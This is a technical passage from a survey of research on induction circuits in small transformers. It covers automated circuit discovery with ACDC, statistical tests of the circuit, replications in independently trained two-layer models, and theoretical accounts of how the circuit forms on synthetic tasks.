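2. At each component, replace what one incoming edge carries with its value on another text, or with zero.
3. Measure how far the reduced model's predictions are from the original model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
4. Delete the edge permanently if the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise restore it.

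The automated search was run on a Redwood two-layer model whose graph has 305 edges. Of these, 192 run from the eight first-layer heads to the queries, keys and values of the eight second-layer heads. Another 48 run from the embedding to the queries, keys and values of all 16 heads, 48 connect each head's queries, keys and values to the head itself, and 17 lead to the output. Counted this way, the simple circuit with head 0.0 and both induction heads has 20 edges.

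With a threshold of 0.5623, ACDC returned a circuit containing heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6. Researchers had identified these heads from their attention patterns, which the algorithm doesn't examine. ACDC found the heads whether it replaced activations with those from other texts or with zeros.

ACDC's test was easier than the one in path patching. It used 40 sequences of 300 tokens and scored only the second B in patterns of the form "A B … A B", where induction gives the right answer. A case like "Newport Jazz" would not count. ACDC also can't find a three-token window, because its graph has no separate nodes for token positions.

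For five other tasks, Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC by how well it recovered a published circuit. They had no end-to-end reference circuit for induction, so they plotted KL divergence against the number of edges kept. ACDC did slightly better than two other methods, one that learns which components to mask and one that ranks them by gradients. In the runs that used zero ablation, ACDC produced all the best trade-offs above 20 edges.

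As a check, they shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer perform induction. A reliable method should find no circuit in the shuffled model. When activations were replaced with zeros, both rival methods could still bring the shuffled model's predictions closer to the original's, so they are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist. A weakness of ACDC on this task was that its results depended on the order in which it tried the heads, and starting with the lowest-numbered ones worked better.

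### Testing the circuit ACDC found

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied statistical tests to the induction circuit that ACDC found using zero ablation. They scored the circuit by the log probability of the correct token.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better about half the time. The circuit did better on only 3% of inputs, so it failed.
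- **Independence.** Without the circuit, the rest of the model should perform no better on inputs the full model finds easy. The test found no sign of dependence (p = 0.67), so the circuit passed.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than edges from a randomly added path. All of them did.

The induction circuit was the only one of four circuits from trained models to pass two of the tests. It was also more faithful to the model than random circuits 30% of the model's size.

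The 3% is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems, because the test measures how often the circuit does worse but not by how much. A circuit that was slightly worse on every input would score 0%. Passing the independence test is also weak evidence, because with only 40 sequences the test could easily have missed a real dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

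Several later benchmarks leave this task out. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC, uses the "John and Mary", docstring and greater-than tasks, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the first two. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores methods by their overlap with manually discovered circuits, so it needs tasks for which such circuits exist. Faster methods have also partly replaced ACDC. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), edge attribution patching estimates every edge's importance from two forward passes and one backward pass, and it recovers known circuits better than ACDC, although its individual estimates are rough.

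In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) searched the weights directly. They trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to find an earlier marker token and predict the token after it. They then split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trained a second network to identify which pieces the model needs for each input. This recovered the expected two-step circuit. The query and key matrices of both heads and the value matrix of the first head needed one piece each, while the second head's value matrix needed eleven.

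Christensen and Smith attribute the eleven pieces to the need to tell 128 possible answers apart. A single piece was probably enough for matching because the model only had to recognise the marker. A head that matches any token with itself would need many more. The reduced model reproduced the original's attention much more closely in the second layer than in the first, so matching the original's output did not guarantee a match at every step.

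In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) instead use theory to derive a small set of matrices for a class of tasks that includes induction. Each matrix performs one elementary operation, such as comparing identical tokens or shifting back one position. Measuring how much of each matrix a trained model's weights contain then shows which circuits the model has learned.

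Weight-based methods don't have to treat the head as the basic unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found previous-token behaviour spread across several heads of one layer in a larger language model. A search that can only keep or delete whole heads would describe such a mechanism poorly.

### Sufficient is not complete

A high proportion explained means that the chosen paths are sufficient to reproduce the heads' effect on the test data. Other paths may also be sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five components, any three determine the outcome, so each of the ten possible sets of three would score 100% while leaving out two working components.

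Redundancy of this kind occurs in induction circuits. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* identifies three previous-token heads in a two-layer model. Each alone is enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. A hypothesis that included only one of the three could score well and still be incomplete.

ACDC can make the same mistake without any warning. Conmy and colleagues built a small network in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC removed the first head it tested, because the second could still produce the output, and then had to keep the second. If a model has two interchangeable previous-token heads, the search order alone may determine which one appears in the final circuit.

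The scores also apply only to the kind of text tested. Two paths whose effects cancel on web pages count as unimportant there, but they might not cancel on source code or repeated random tokens. Even on web pages, an average score can hide rare inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat path patching as one line of evidence to combine with detailed analysis of the mechanism.

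## Replications in independently trained language models

The causal scrubbing, path patching and ACDC experiments all used two-layer models from Redwood Research. If the same circuit appears in models that other people trained on other text, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

In a strong replication, another team would train a model on different text, or with a different position encoding, and find a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. The team would also show that the K-composition term between the heads matches tokens with themselves, that the induction head's OV circuit copies, and that blocking the path between the heads damages predictions on repeated text. No single replication covers all of this, and a weak one would show only that another model continues repeated random sequences.

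Models trained from different random weights can have the same function in differently numbered heads of a layer. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights leaves the model unchanged.

### The model in the ARENA exercise

In an exercise from ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, students find an induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only transformer. According to *induction_experiment.py*, a script built on the exercise, the model has 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 dimensions, heads of 64 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. These are the usual dimensions of Anthropic's small models. With a vocabulary of 50,278 tokens, the model has about 84 million parameters, most of them in the embedding and unembedding. The user callummcdougall hosts the weights on Hugging Face as *attn_only_2L_half*.

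The model has no layer normalisation, so its attention scores split exactly into the terms derived earlier, with no scale factors that depend on the text. It adds position vectors only to the inputs of the queries and keys, a design known as Shortformer. Anthropic's models in effect use the same design.

*ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the exercise, lists the tests in order. Students run the model on a repeated random sequence, record its activations and look for attention patterns typical of the two head types. The guide treats these patterns only as clues about where to look. Students then measure how much each head contributes to the correct answer, remove heads to see whether predictions on the repeat get worse, and finally examine the weights.

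The contribution measure, direct logit attribution, uses the fact that the logits are a sum. If r_h(i) is what head h adds at position i, its contribution to the logit of the next token is

t_{i+1}^T W_U r_h(i)

Induction heads should score highly on this measure during the repeat. The previous-token head may score close to zero even though the circuit depends on it, because it acts mainly through the induction heads' keys. A student who discarded every low-scoring head could therefore lose the previous-token head, which is half of the circuit.

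*Induction circuits*, a set of student notes whose results appear to come from this exercise, identifies head 0.7 as the previous-token head and heads 1.4 and 1.10 as the induction heads. The test text was a start token followed by 50 random tokens and then a copy of those 50. In the copy, each induction head attended 49 positions back, to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. According to the notes, both heads build their keys from the output of head 0.7.

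### Why two heads may copy better than one

When heads 1.4 and 1.10 attend to the same source position, their outputs add, so what the model copies depends on the sum of their copying matrices. Each matrix has rank at most 64, but the sum can have rank 128 and can copy tokens that neither head copies alone.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this. Suppose the two heads have the copying matrices

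P = [[3, 0, 4], [4, 3, 0], [0, 4, 3]]

R = [[3, 4, 0], [0, 3, 4], [4, 0, 3]]

In each matrix, the diagonal entry of every column is 3, but another entry is 4. Either head on its own would therefore raise the wrong token most, whichever token it attended to. Their sum is

P + R = [[6, 4, 4], [4, 6, 4], [4, 4, 6]]

Now the diagonal entry is the largest in all three columns. Both heads increase the correct token's entry, but their errors fall on different entries, so the correct contributions add up while the errors are spread out. If the errors of several heads are independent and of similar size, doubling the number of heads doubles the correct entry but increases the typical error by a factor of only √2.

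Two heads can also complement each other by dividing the vocabulary, so that each copies the tokens the other handles badly. Comparing the tokens each head copies correctly would help to distinguish this arrangement from one in which the heads' mistakes cancel. If the heads divide the vocabulary, the two sets of tokens should overlap little and together cover most of the vocabulary. If their mistakes cancel, the sum of the two heads should also copy tokens that neither head copies correctly alone.

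Matching does not benefit in the same way, because each head applies its own softmax to its own scores and the two matching matrices never add. Each head has to find the right source by itself, so a low share of correct rows in its matching matrix is a more serious problem than a low share of correct columns in its copying matrix.

Complementary heads also complicate ablation, because removing one can do more damage than removing both. If both heads in the example attend fully to the first token and nothing else affects the logits, that token gets a probability of 79%. Removing R lowers this to 27%, while removing both heads lowers it only to 33%. If two heads duplicate each other, removing one does almost no damage. Ablating each head separately and then both together therefore shows their combined effect much better than either test alone.

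### attn-only-2l

TransformerLens includes a different two-layer model, attn-only-2l, that is easy to confuse with this one. It has only eight heads per layer, so it can't contain a head 1.10, and Yamagiwa and colleagues note that it has layer normalisation. Its weights appear to be those that Nanda published as *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*. The name indicates that the model has a width of 512 and was trained on computer code and C4, a collection of web pages.

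Their Projection Kernel test, described earlier, linked both of the strongest previous-token heads in this model to its strongest induction head. This is evidence of K-composition between the expected types of head in a second network with a different width and normalisation. The replication isn't entirely separate from Anthropic's work, though, since Nanda co-authored Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers.

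### A small model followed through training

The most detailed replication by a separate team is Hoogland, Wang and colleagues' (2024) *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (also titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*). Several of them work at Timaeus, a research organisation, and at the University of Melbourne. They copied the attention-only design to compare their results with Anthropic's, but trained a much smaller model.

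The two-layer model has eight heads per layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, heads of 32 dimensions and a context of 1,024 tokens. Its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens is a shortened version of GPT-2's. It has 3,355,016 parameters and a one-layer version has 3,091,336, so the second layer accounts for 8% of the total. It was trained on about 5 billion tokens from a filtered subset of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources.

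Halving the head size makes matching less precise, but it should still be precise enough. In the earlier calculation with random token vectors, a match strength of 16 put 99.8% of the attention on the correct source with 64 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens. With 32 dimensions and a context of 1,024 tokens, the same strength puts about 99.4% there.

### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training run into stages using a statistic that contains no information about individual heads. The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given point. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

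V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For example, if the loss is w_1² + w_2², the allowed settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w_1² alone, w_2 can take any value, so the allowed settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged, so one can also read λ as a measure of the model's complexity.

The team estimated λ at many points in training by taking a random walk through weights near the current ones and measuring the average rise in loss. They set the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the curve of these estimates. The quantity λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has usually not reached, but the estimates were stable in practice. The boundaries depend on choices such as how much to smooth the curve.

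| Stage | Training steps | Tokens seen by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | The model starts to use positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | Two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the gain from context grows |
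| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 billion | No major change identified |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible bigram predictions. Setting the position vectors to zero had almost no effect on the loss until then, but increased it afterward. In LM2, the model improved on fragments such as "L", "in", "ux". Predicting "ux" with confidence requires both preceding tokens, so a first-layer head that attends to the previous token is already useful there. This may help explain why previous-token heads formed before induction heads.

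λ fell during LM3, but it fell similarly between steps 400 and 900 in the one-layer model, which cannot K-compose, so the fall does not by itself show that the circuit was forming. Hoogland and colleagues do not explain either fall. The evidence for the circuit comes from their measurements of the heads, and the stages are mainly useful for knowing when to look for changes.

### The heads and their composition

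Heads 0.1 and 0.4 became the previous-token heads, and heads 1.6 and 1.7 became the induction heads. K-composition scores between the previous-token heads and the induction heads rose during stages LM3 and LM4, while the induction heads' scores with other first-layer heads later fell. Growing weights alone can't explain this pattern, because composition scores are normalized for weight size. The induction heads' keys came to depend more on the outputs of heads 0.1 and 0.4 and less on those of the other first-layer heads.

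Hoogland and colleagues used the composition scores to identify the circuit's first-layer heads. They separately measured attention to the previous token at the last position of 10,000 random sequences. The definition of a composition score doesn't favour heads that attend one position back, so the agreement between the two measures is good evidence for the proposed circuit. But the paper reports neither the eigenvalues nor the diagonal of the matching matrix, so it doesn't show from the weights that the keys match identical tokens.

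The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to compose during stage LM2. Hoogland and colleagues write that this happened before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. That seems too strong, because they also report that some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token during LM2. The claim fits the second-layer heads better, since their prefix matching increased only in LM4.

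The team measured prefix matching on random 128-token sequences in which one token, A, appears once in each half and a token B follows the first A. The distance between the two A's varies and only one token matches, which avoids two weaknesses of the repeated-block test.

The paper's appendix defines this score as attention from the second A to the first A, but an induction head should attend to B. Taken literally, this definition would give a perfect induction head a score of zero and a head that attends to copies of its own token a score of 1. The wording is probably a mistake, since the appendix attributes the measure to Olsson and colleagues. Other results also suggest induction. A head that attended only to copies of the current token could compare token embeddings directly and would not need K-composition with a previous-token head. During LM3 and LM4, the model also got better at completing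 "Dursley" after the name had appeared once in the text.

The team did not ablate individual heads of the language model. They removed only the position vectors, which the model needs for both n-grams and induction. Their evidence that the circuit causes the gain from context therefore comes mostly from timing.

### A different shape for positions

This model learned its position vectors. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among them, so they lay close to a line, possibly a curved one, rather than on the circles of a sinusoidal encoding.

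A perfectly straight line would not be enough for a previous-token head. If keys change linearly with position, the score for a given destination rises or falls steadily along the text and can't peak at the previous token. A curved line can supply the missing term. Suppose a head uses the score

−c(i − 1 − j)² = −cj² + 2c(i − 1)j − c(i − 1)²

The attention score −(j − (i − 1))² = −j² + 2j(i − 1) − (i − 1)² is highest at j = i − 1. The last term is the same for every source, so the softmax cancels it. The head then needs only keys that contain j and j², and queries that contain i − 1 and a constant. The curvature could provide j². This is one possible mechanism, and the paper does not establish how heads 0.1 and 0.4 find the previous position. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that an arrangement close to a line helps one head attend to several recent tokens at once.

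### Follow-up work and random seeds

Two later papers use susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies the method to two-layer models with the architecture and training used by Hoogland and colleagues. It reports that the analysis automatically identifies the induction circuit and different roles for the attention heads. This result is useful corroboration because the method doesn't start from attention patterns or composition scores.

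*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the original trained network and takes its head labels from the earlier work, so agreement about the labels is not an independent replication. The labels include two previous-token heads, two induction heads, and a current-token head, 0.5.

Training with more seeds would provide a replication, at least within this architecture. Hoogland and colleagues trained five models with different initial weights and data order, and the curve for λ showed stages LM1 to LM4 in all five. LM5 split into further stages in three of them. However, they compared only the stages across these models, and the detailed measurements of heads come from a single run. *Embryology of a Language Model* adds three models with other seeds. If none of these overlap with the first five, there are eight trained copies of the architecture.

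### Comparing the models

| Model | Heads per layer | Training text and positions | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | 12 | Sinusoidal positions in queries and keys only | One | Several | Patterns, eigenvalues, composition, ablation |
| Redwood's | 8 | OpenWebText; positions in queries and keys only | 0.0 | 1.5, 1.6 | Patterns, causal scrubbing, path patching, ACDC |
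| ARENA exercise | 12 | Positions in queries and keys only | 0.7 | 1.4, 1.10 | Patterns, logit attribution, ablation, weights |
| attn-only-2l | 8 | C4 and code | Top two examined | Top two examined | Patterns, composition, Projection Kernel |
| Hoogland and colleagues | 8 | Filtered Pile; learned positions in queries and keys only | 0.1, 0.4 | 1.6, 1.7 | Patterns, composition, training stages, susceptibilities |

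The five models differ in size and training text, but all have previous-token heads in the first layer and more than one induction head in the second. For three of them (Anthropic's, attn-only-2l and the one from Hoogland and colleagues), scores computed from the weights also link the previous-token heads to the induction heads' keys.

The minimal pair of heads recurs across models more reliably than any particular set of additional paths. The number of previous-token heads varies, as does the extra information available to the induction heads. Anthropic's corrected diagram adds a connection from a head that attends to the last several tokens, while Redwood's results suggest a window of three tokens and a second encoding of the current token. The current-token head in the model of Hoogland and colleagues could provide a similar encoding, but confirming this would require testing what the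 induction heads' queries use.

The causal evidence has been replicated much less widely than the attention patterns. Of these studies, only those on Redwood's models intervene separately on the path from the previous-token head to the induction heads' keys.

The models also handle position more similarly than they appear to from the list. At least four of the five keep position vectors out of the residual stream, which rules out the Q-composition route described earlier. Finding K-composition in all four is therefore weak evidence about which route a two-layer model would learn if both were available. Researchers could test this directly by training the same architecture several times with position vectors added to the stream and measuring both kinds of composition each time.

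## Synthetic-task models whose weights can be read in full

The smallest language model discussed so far has 5,000 tokens, 16 attention heads and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its tokens have to share directions, and several heads may each compute part of the same function, so researchers describe its matrices with summary statistics. Models trained on artificial tasks avoid both problems. If such a model has a few dozen tokens, one head per layer and a wide residual stream, researchers can rewrite every weight matrix as a small table whose rows and columns are tokens and positions. The table shows which terms of the attention score are large and which are missing.

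### One pattern in each matrix

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only model to look up labels. Each sequence contains eight pairs of an item and a label, followed by one of the items again. The model has to predict that item's label:

[A][B] [C][D] [E][F] … [C] → [D]

The 16 tokens in the pairs are all different and come from a vocabulary of 32. Every sequence has a new random pairing, so there is no fixed pairing to memorise. Each sequence starts at a random place among 32 positions, and only the final prediction counts towards the loss. Training took 300 steps of 512 sequences each.

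The model has a standard residual stream and the usual four matrices per head, but no layer normalisation. Its stream has 2,048 dimensions and is initially built from 64 vectors, one for each token and one for each position. The first head can add a transformed copy of each of these, and the second head can add transformed copies of both sets, so the stream is made up of at most 256 different vectors. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions barely overlap, so multiplying a weight matrix by these vectors on each side gives a table in which each row and column corresponds to a known vector.

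| Matrix | Block with the large entries | Pattern | Step of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer QK circuit | Positions with positions | Line just below the diagonal | Each position attends to the one before |
| Second-layer QK circuit | Current token with the token the first head moved | Diagonal | The repeated item attends to its label |
| Output | Token the second head moved, with its logit | Diagonal | The label's logit rises |

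The diagonal in the second row belongs to the matching matrix, and the one in the third row to the copying matrix. Both matrices are only 32 by 32 here. The second-layer table also contains the direct, Q-composition and joint terms from the derivation, but none of these shows a pattern of comparable size. There is some noise, which Muşat and colleagues attribute to the random starting weights and batches.

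Most of the language models in the replications keep position vectors out of the residual stream, which rules out induction by Q-composition. Those replications therefore left open which kind of composition a model learns when both are possible. This model adds position vectors to the stream, so it could have learned either, and it learned K-composition, though this is only one model on one task.

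The model is readable partly because its residual stream has 32 dimensions for every starting vector, while Anthropic's small models have about 65 tokens for every dimension. Its heads are also as wide as the stream, so they don't have to compress a large vocabulary into 64 dimensions. The task rewards only lookup, so training doesn't push the heads toward other functions, whereas head 1.5 in Redwood's model seems to have taken some on.

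### Why nineteen numbers describe the training

To explain how these patterns arise, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further. Items, labels and positions become random vectors of length D. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, a swap they write as a matrix M. One merged matrix replaces W_Q and W_K in each layer, and there are no value or output matrices. Each head appends what it retrieves to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the vectors in the stream cannot overlap. The model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D is 32.

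They prove that training can use only 19 dimensions of this space, whatever the size of the model or the task. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All weights start at zero.
- Each step follows the average gradient over all possible sequences (the population loss), not the gradient of a random batch.
- The data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors, leaves their distribution unchanged.

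The argument rests on symmetry. Rotating every item and label by the same matrix E doesn't change the distribution, so it can't change the average gradient. But the rotation also turns any block G of the gradient that links tokens with tokens into E G E^T. The block must therefore satisfy

G = E G E^T

for every rotation or reflection E. Flipping the sign of one coordinate shows that all off-diagonal entries are zero, and swapping two coordinates shows that the diagonal entries are equal. Only multiples of the identity matrix remain. Blocks that link tokens with positions must be zero, and blocks that link positions with positions can contain only multiples of the identity and of M. Weights that start at zero therefore keep this form throughout training.

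The first layer has three free numbers, the second has 12 and the output has four. The second layer's 12 include three for each group of terms in the derivation (direct, Q-composition, K-composition and joint). The theorem therefore allows all four kinds of mechanism but doesn't predict which one the model will learn.

In the experiments, three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
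- β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has retrieved a copy of that item.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues then trained the model by adjusting only these three numbers. The loss fell in almost the same way but slightly sooner, so training does not need the other 16 numbers. Ordinary training on random batches also produced weights with the predicted block structure.

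The 19 numbers can also be set to implement a Q-composition solution. The first layer would match the repeated item with its earlier copy and fetch that copy's position, and the second layer would use M to find the label. Training doesn't find this solution, likely because untrained attention is uniform. At the repeated item, the first head then retrieves the positions of all pairs equally, so the query has no information about which pair to choose. The keys do have some information because the causal mask lets the average retrieved at the correct label include the repeated item, while the averages at earlier labels do not. K-composition therefore gets a useful gradient before the first layer has learned anything.

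### The order of learning and the effect of context length

With only α, β and γ free, one can write the whole course of training as three equations. Here Muşat and colleagues assume that all input vectors are perpendicular and of length one, that the query always refers to the last of the N pairs, and that learning is continuous. They also use a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, which is not standard. The attention on the correct label is then

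s / (s + 2N − 1), with s = exp(β e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2))

β is multiplied by the share of the last label's first-layer attention that goes to its own item. Muşat and colleagues prove that γ always reaches 1/2 first, then β, then α.

The output weight γ can grow immediately because even uniform attention retrieves an average that contains the correct label. This lowers the loss only slightly, from 1 to 1 − 1/(2N) at the best value of γ, or about 0.94 with eight pairs. Once γ has grown, β can grow slowly. The correct label gets only a small share of the second head's attention, and the item makes up only a small share of what the first head retrieved at that label's position. Both shares scale as 1/N, so the gradient for β scales as 1/N². The gradient for α is proportional to β, so α can grow only after β has started to grow.

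As a result, the time until γ emerges grows in proportion to N, the number of pairs, and the times for β and α grow as N². Doubling N makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. Measured training times followed the quadratic curve.

α reaches the threshold of 1/2 early in the process. With eight pairs, the correct label then gets only about 7% of the attention, compared with 6.25% under uniform attention. But the quadratic law doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. In an approximate solution of the equations for large N, α reaches 1/2 at a time of about 1.7N², and attention suddenly concentrates on the correct label at about 2.5N².

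Muşat and colleagues suggest that the N² law could help explain an earlier finding that in-context learning develops more readily when items appear in bursts. Bursts bring repeated items closer together, which shortens the effective context. This is still a hypothesis, and the law doesn't apply directly to language models because it depends on attention that starts out uniform, pairs that are all equally distant in meaning, and a loss that only lookup can reduce.

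### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues used a task closer to text, with 256-character sequences that mostly follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, however, each of a few trigger characters always precedes the same output character, which is chosen at random for that sequence. For example, if "a" is a trigger and its output is "b", then "b" follows every "a" in that sequence. After a trigger's first occurrence, a model can predict its output by induction but not from general statistics. An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted over 99% of these outputs when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model predicted about 55%.

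To make the weights readable, the team fixed the embeddings, the position vectors and several other matrices at random values. They also set W_Q to the identity, so that each layer's key matrix is its whole QK circuit. Three attention matrices remain to learn, and the ideal form of each is a sum of outer products:

W_K¹ = Σ_t p_t p_{t−1}^T

W_K² = Σ_k w_k (Φ w_k)^T

W_O² = Σ_k u_k (W_V² w_k)^T

The superscripts 1 and 2 mark the layer, p_t stands for position t, and u_k is the unembedding vector of token k. As in the derivation, w_k is the token's embedding, Φ is the first head's OV circuit, and each term in a sum stores one association. The second formula is the matching matrix from the derivation.

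Φ, the first head's OV circuit, can stay random throughout training. If the residual stream is wide enough, a random Φ already keeps the record of the previous token separate from the embeddings, and the later head's key matrix W_K² can learn to read whatever encoding Φ produces.

Gradient descent is well suited to building sums of outer products between output and input vectors. Bietti and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier with fixed embeddings, every gradient step adds multiples of these products to the weight matrix. They tracked each weight matrix's recall, the share of inputs for which the correct output gets the highest score.

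After training, the correct associations dominated all three matrices, but not evenly. The first layer stored later positions more weakly than early ones, probably because a trigger's first occurrence usually comes early. The second layer's key matrix was weaker for some characters, apparently the capitals, which are triggers less often. All output characters had appeared equally often in training, and the output matrix was nearly uniform.

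The choice of triggers had a larger effect. The second head performed induction only after "a" and "t" when those were always the triggers, but after any repeated character when the triggers varied. A head can therefore use the two-layer mechanism without learning the general rule if training rewards matching for only a few tokens. Such a head's matching matrix would have large diagonal entries for those tokens and small ones elsewhere.

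### The same order in both tasks, but not in text

Bietti and colleagues also held some matrices fixed for the first 300 steps. The output matrix could learn its associations while attention was untrained and nearly uniform, but the key matrices learned nothing until it had done so. The second layer's keys were easier to learn before the first layer's than after, although learning both together worked better still. This order agrees with the result of Muşat and colleagues.

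| Part of the circuit | Muşat and colleagues | Bietti and colleagues | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the attended token to the output | γ | W_O² | First |
| Matching the current token with the stored one | β | W_K² | Second |
| Attending to the previous position | α | W_K¹ | Last |

Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, one on each matrix in this order, are enough to produce the circuit when the vocabulary is large and the residual stream is wide. However, the proof assumes much of the circuit's structure. In the derivation of the second layer's key matrix, the keys receive only the first head's output, and the queries and values receive only the embeddings. The first layer's attention can use only positions. K-composition is then the only option, so the theorem shows that gradient steps can produce the circuit, but not that a model would learn it if it had alternatives.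 The experiments are better evidence on that point, because their second head reads the whole residual stream.

The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed through training learned the parts in a different order, starting with the previous-token heads. The tasks can explain the difference. In both artificial tasks, the previous token is useful only for induction, so a previous-token head doesn't help until the rest of the circuit can use its output. In real text, such a head is useful even without induction.

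The clear separation of roles also depends on having one head per layer. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head still accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, but induction was spread across the second-layer heads. Bietti and colleagues note that one can then no longer tell from the architecture which matrix should store which association. Other simplifications seem to matter less, since recall developed similarly in a model with trained embeddings, layer normalisation and an MLP layer.

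### Measuring whether the heads share a subspace

Song and colleagues kept more of a normal transformer. Their two-layer model has one head per layer and no MLP layers, but it learns all its matrices and uses layer normalisation, dropout and rotary position encoding. The residual stream has 64 dimensions and the vocabulary has 64 tokens. Each training sequence contains a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appears twice among other random tokens. To test whether the model had learned a general rule, they used 25-token segments and a different token distribution.

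The team wanted to know whether the second head reads from the directions in which the first head writes. They took the ten strongest directions that the first head's OV circuit writes to and the ten strongest key directions that the second head's QK circuit reads. With these as the columns of V and U, the subspace matching score is

σ_max(U^T V)

The largest singular value of U^T V equals the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. It stayed close to its initial level until about step 2,000, then rose sharply just as the model began to copy correctly on both kinds of test sequence. The diagonal score from the section on reading the weights rose at the same time, which means the product W_QK W_OV had come to resemble a multiple of the identity. A one-layer model had not learned to copy after 20,000 steps.

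The subspace score alone is a weak test, because one shared direction is enough for a perfect score and two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space score about 0.7. Averaging over all ten angles is stricter, with a random baseline of about 0.4, and gave similar results, as did using 5, 15 or 20 directions. Two heads could also share a subspace but scramble the tokens within it. The diagonal score helps detect this, because a multiple of the identity matches each token with itself.

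When all the repeated segments in the training data came from a pool of fewer than about 740, the model didn't learn to copy new segments within 20,000 steps. With a pool of 100, it memorised the segments instead. Its two heads attended in patterns unrelated to the repetition, and the matching scores developed very differently. The model could therefore perform well on its training distribution without the circuit, but copying unfamiliar segments coincided with having the circuit.

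### Disturbing the match in larger models

Song and colleagues didn't disturb the match in the two-layer model, so the evidence from that model is limited to timing. They intervened instead on pretrained language models, from GPT-2 to models with several billion parameters. In GPT-2, as described earlier, exchanging QK matrices among induction heads did little harm, and a 50-dimensional subspace was nearly sufficient for copying.

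As a control for the exchange test, the team replaced the induction heads' QK matrices with matrices from heads outside the group, and the probability of the correct token fell much further. They found the same contrast when they exchanged the OV matrices of previous-token heads. The other models gave similar results in both tests, with a subspace of about 5% of the stream's dimensions.

Keeping only the shared subspace is more informative than removing it, because removing the strongest directions from a quarter of a model's heads might damage copying for many reasons. Copying survives when those heads can use only 5% of the stream, which is hard to explain unless that 5% carries the information they need. However, the team chose the heads for these tests partly by their diagonal scores, which favours pairs that already match, so the tests don't show how many induction heads in a large model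 work this way.

In the study's small model, the match forms between a single pair of heads, with a vocabulary no larger than the width of the residual stream. The large-model experiments complement this result by showing that disturbing a shared subspace affects copying. However, the effect could pass through many heads and MLP layers, so these experiments don't isolate the same match between two heads.

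### Matching continuous vectors

Induction doesn't require a vocabulary. In Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the context consists of independent random vectors e_1 to e_T. The model also receives a query e that is correlated with one of them, at a hidden position t_0, and has to predict a fixed linear function of the next vector:

e = C e_{t_0} + noise

target = W e_{t_0+1} + noise

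C sets the strength of the correlation, and W is a fixed matrix. All the context vectors come from the same distribution, so the model can identify the match only by its similarity to the query. That similarity is imperfect, with a correlation of about 0.7 between corresponding entries in a typical setting. The model therefore has to find the best match, as an induction head does when a text repeats itself approximately.

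Gonon and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with nine heads per layer and MLPs. In a representative run with eight context vectors, no head had a clear role at step 120. By step 200, the loss had dropped, first-layer heads attended to the previous vector, and second-layer heads attended to the vector after the match. The same thing happened in every setting where a model solved the task, including models with up to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. One-layer models never solved it.

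These models can't be read like the item-label model, because they have no tokens to label the rows and columns of their weight matrices, and they have many heads and feed-forward layers. The evidence therefore consists of attention patterns. Attention scores in short contexts also need a baseline. By the paper's estimate, an untrained head in a context of eight vectors scores about 0.34 for attending to the previous vector, while the trained heads scored close to 1.

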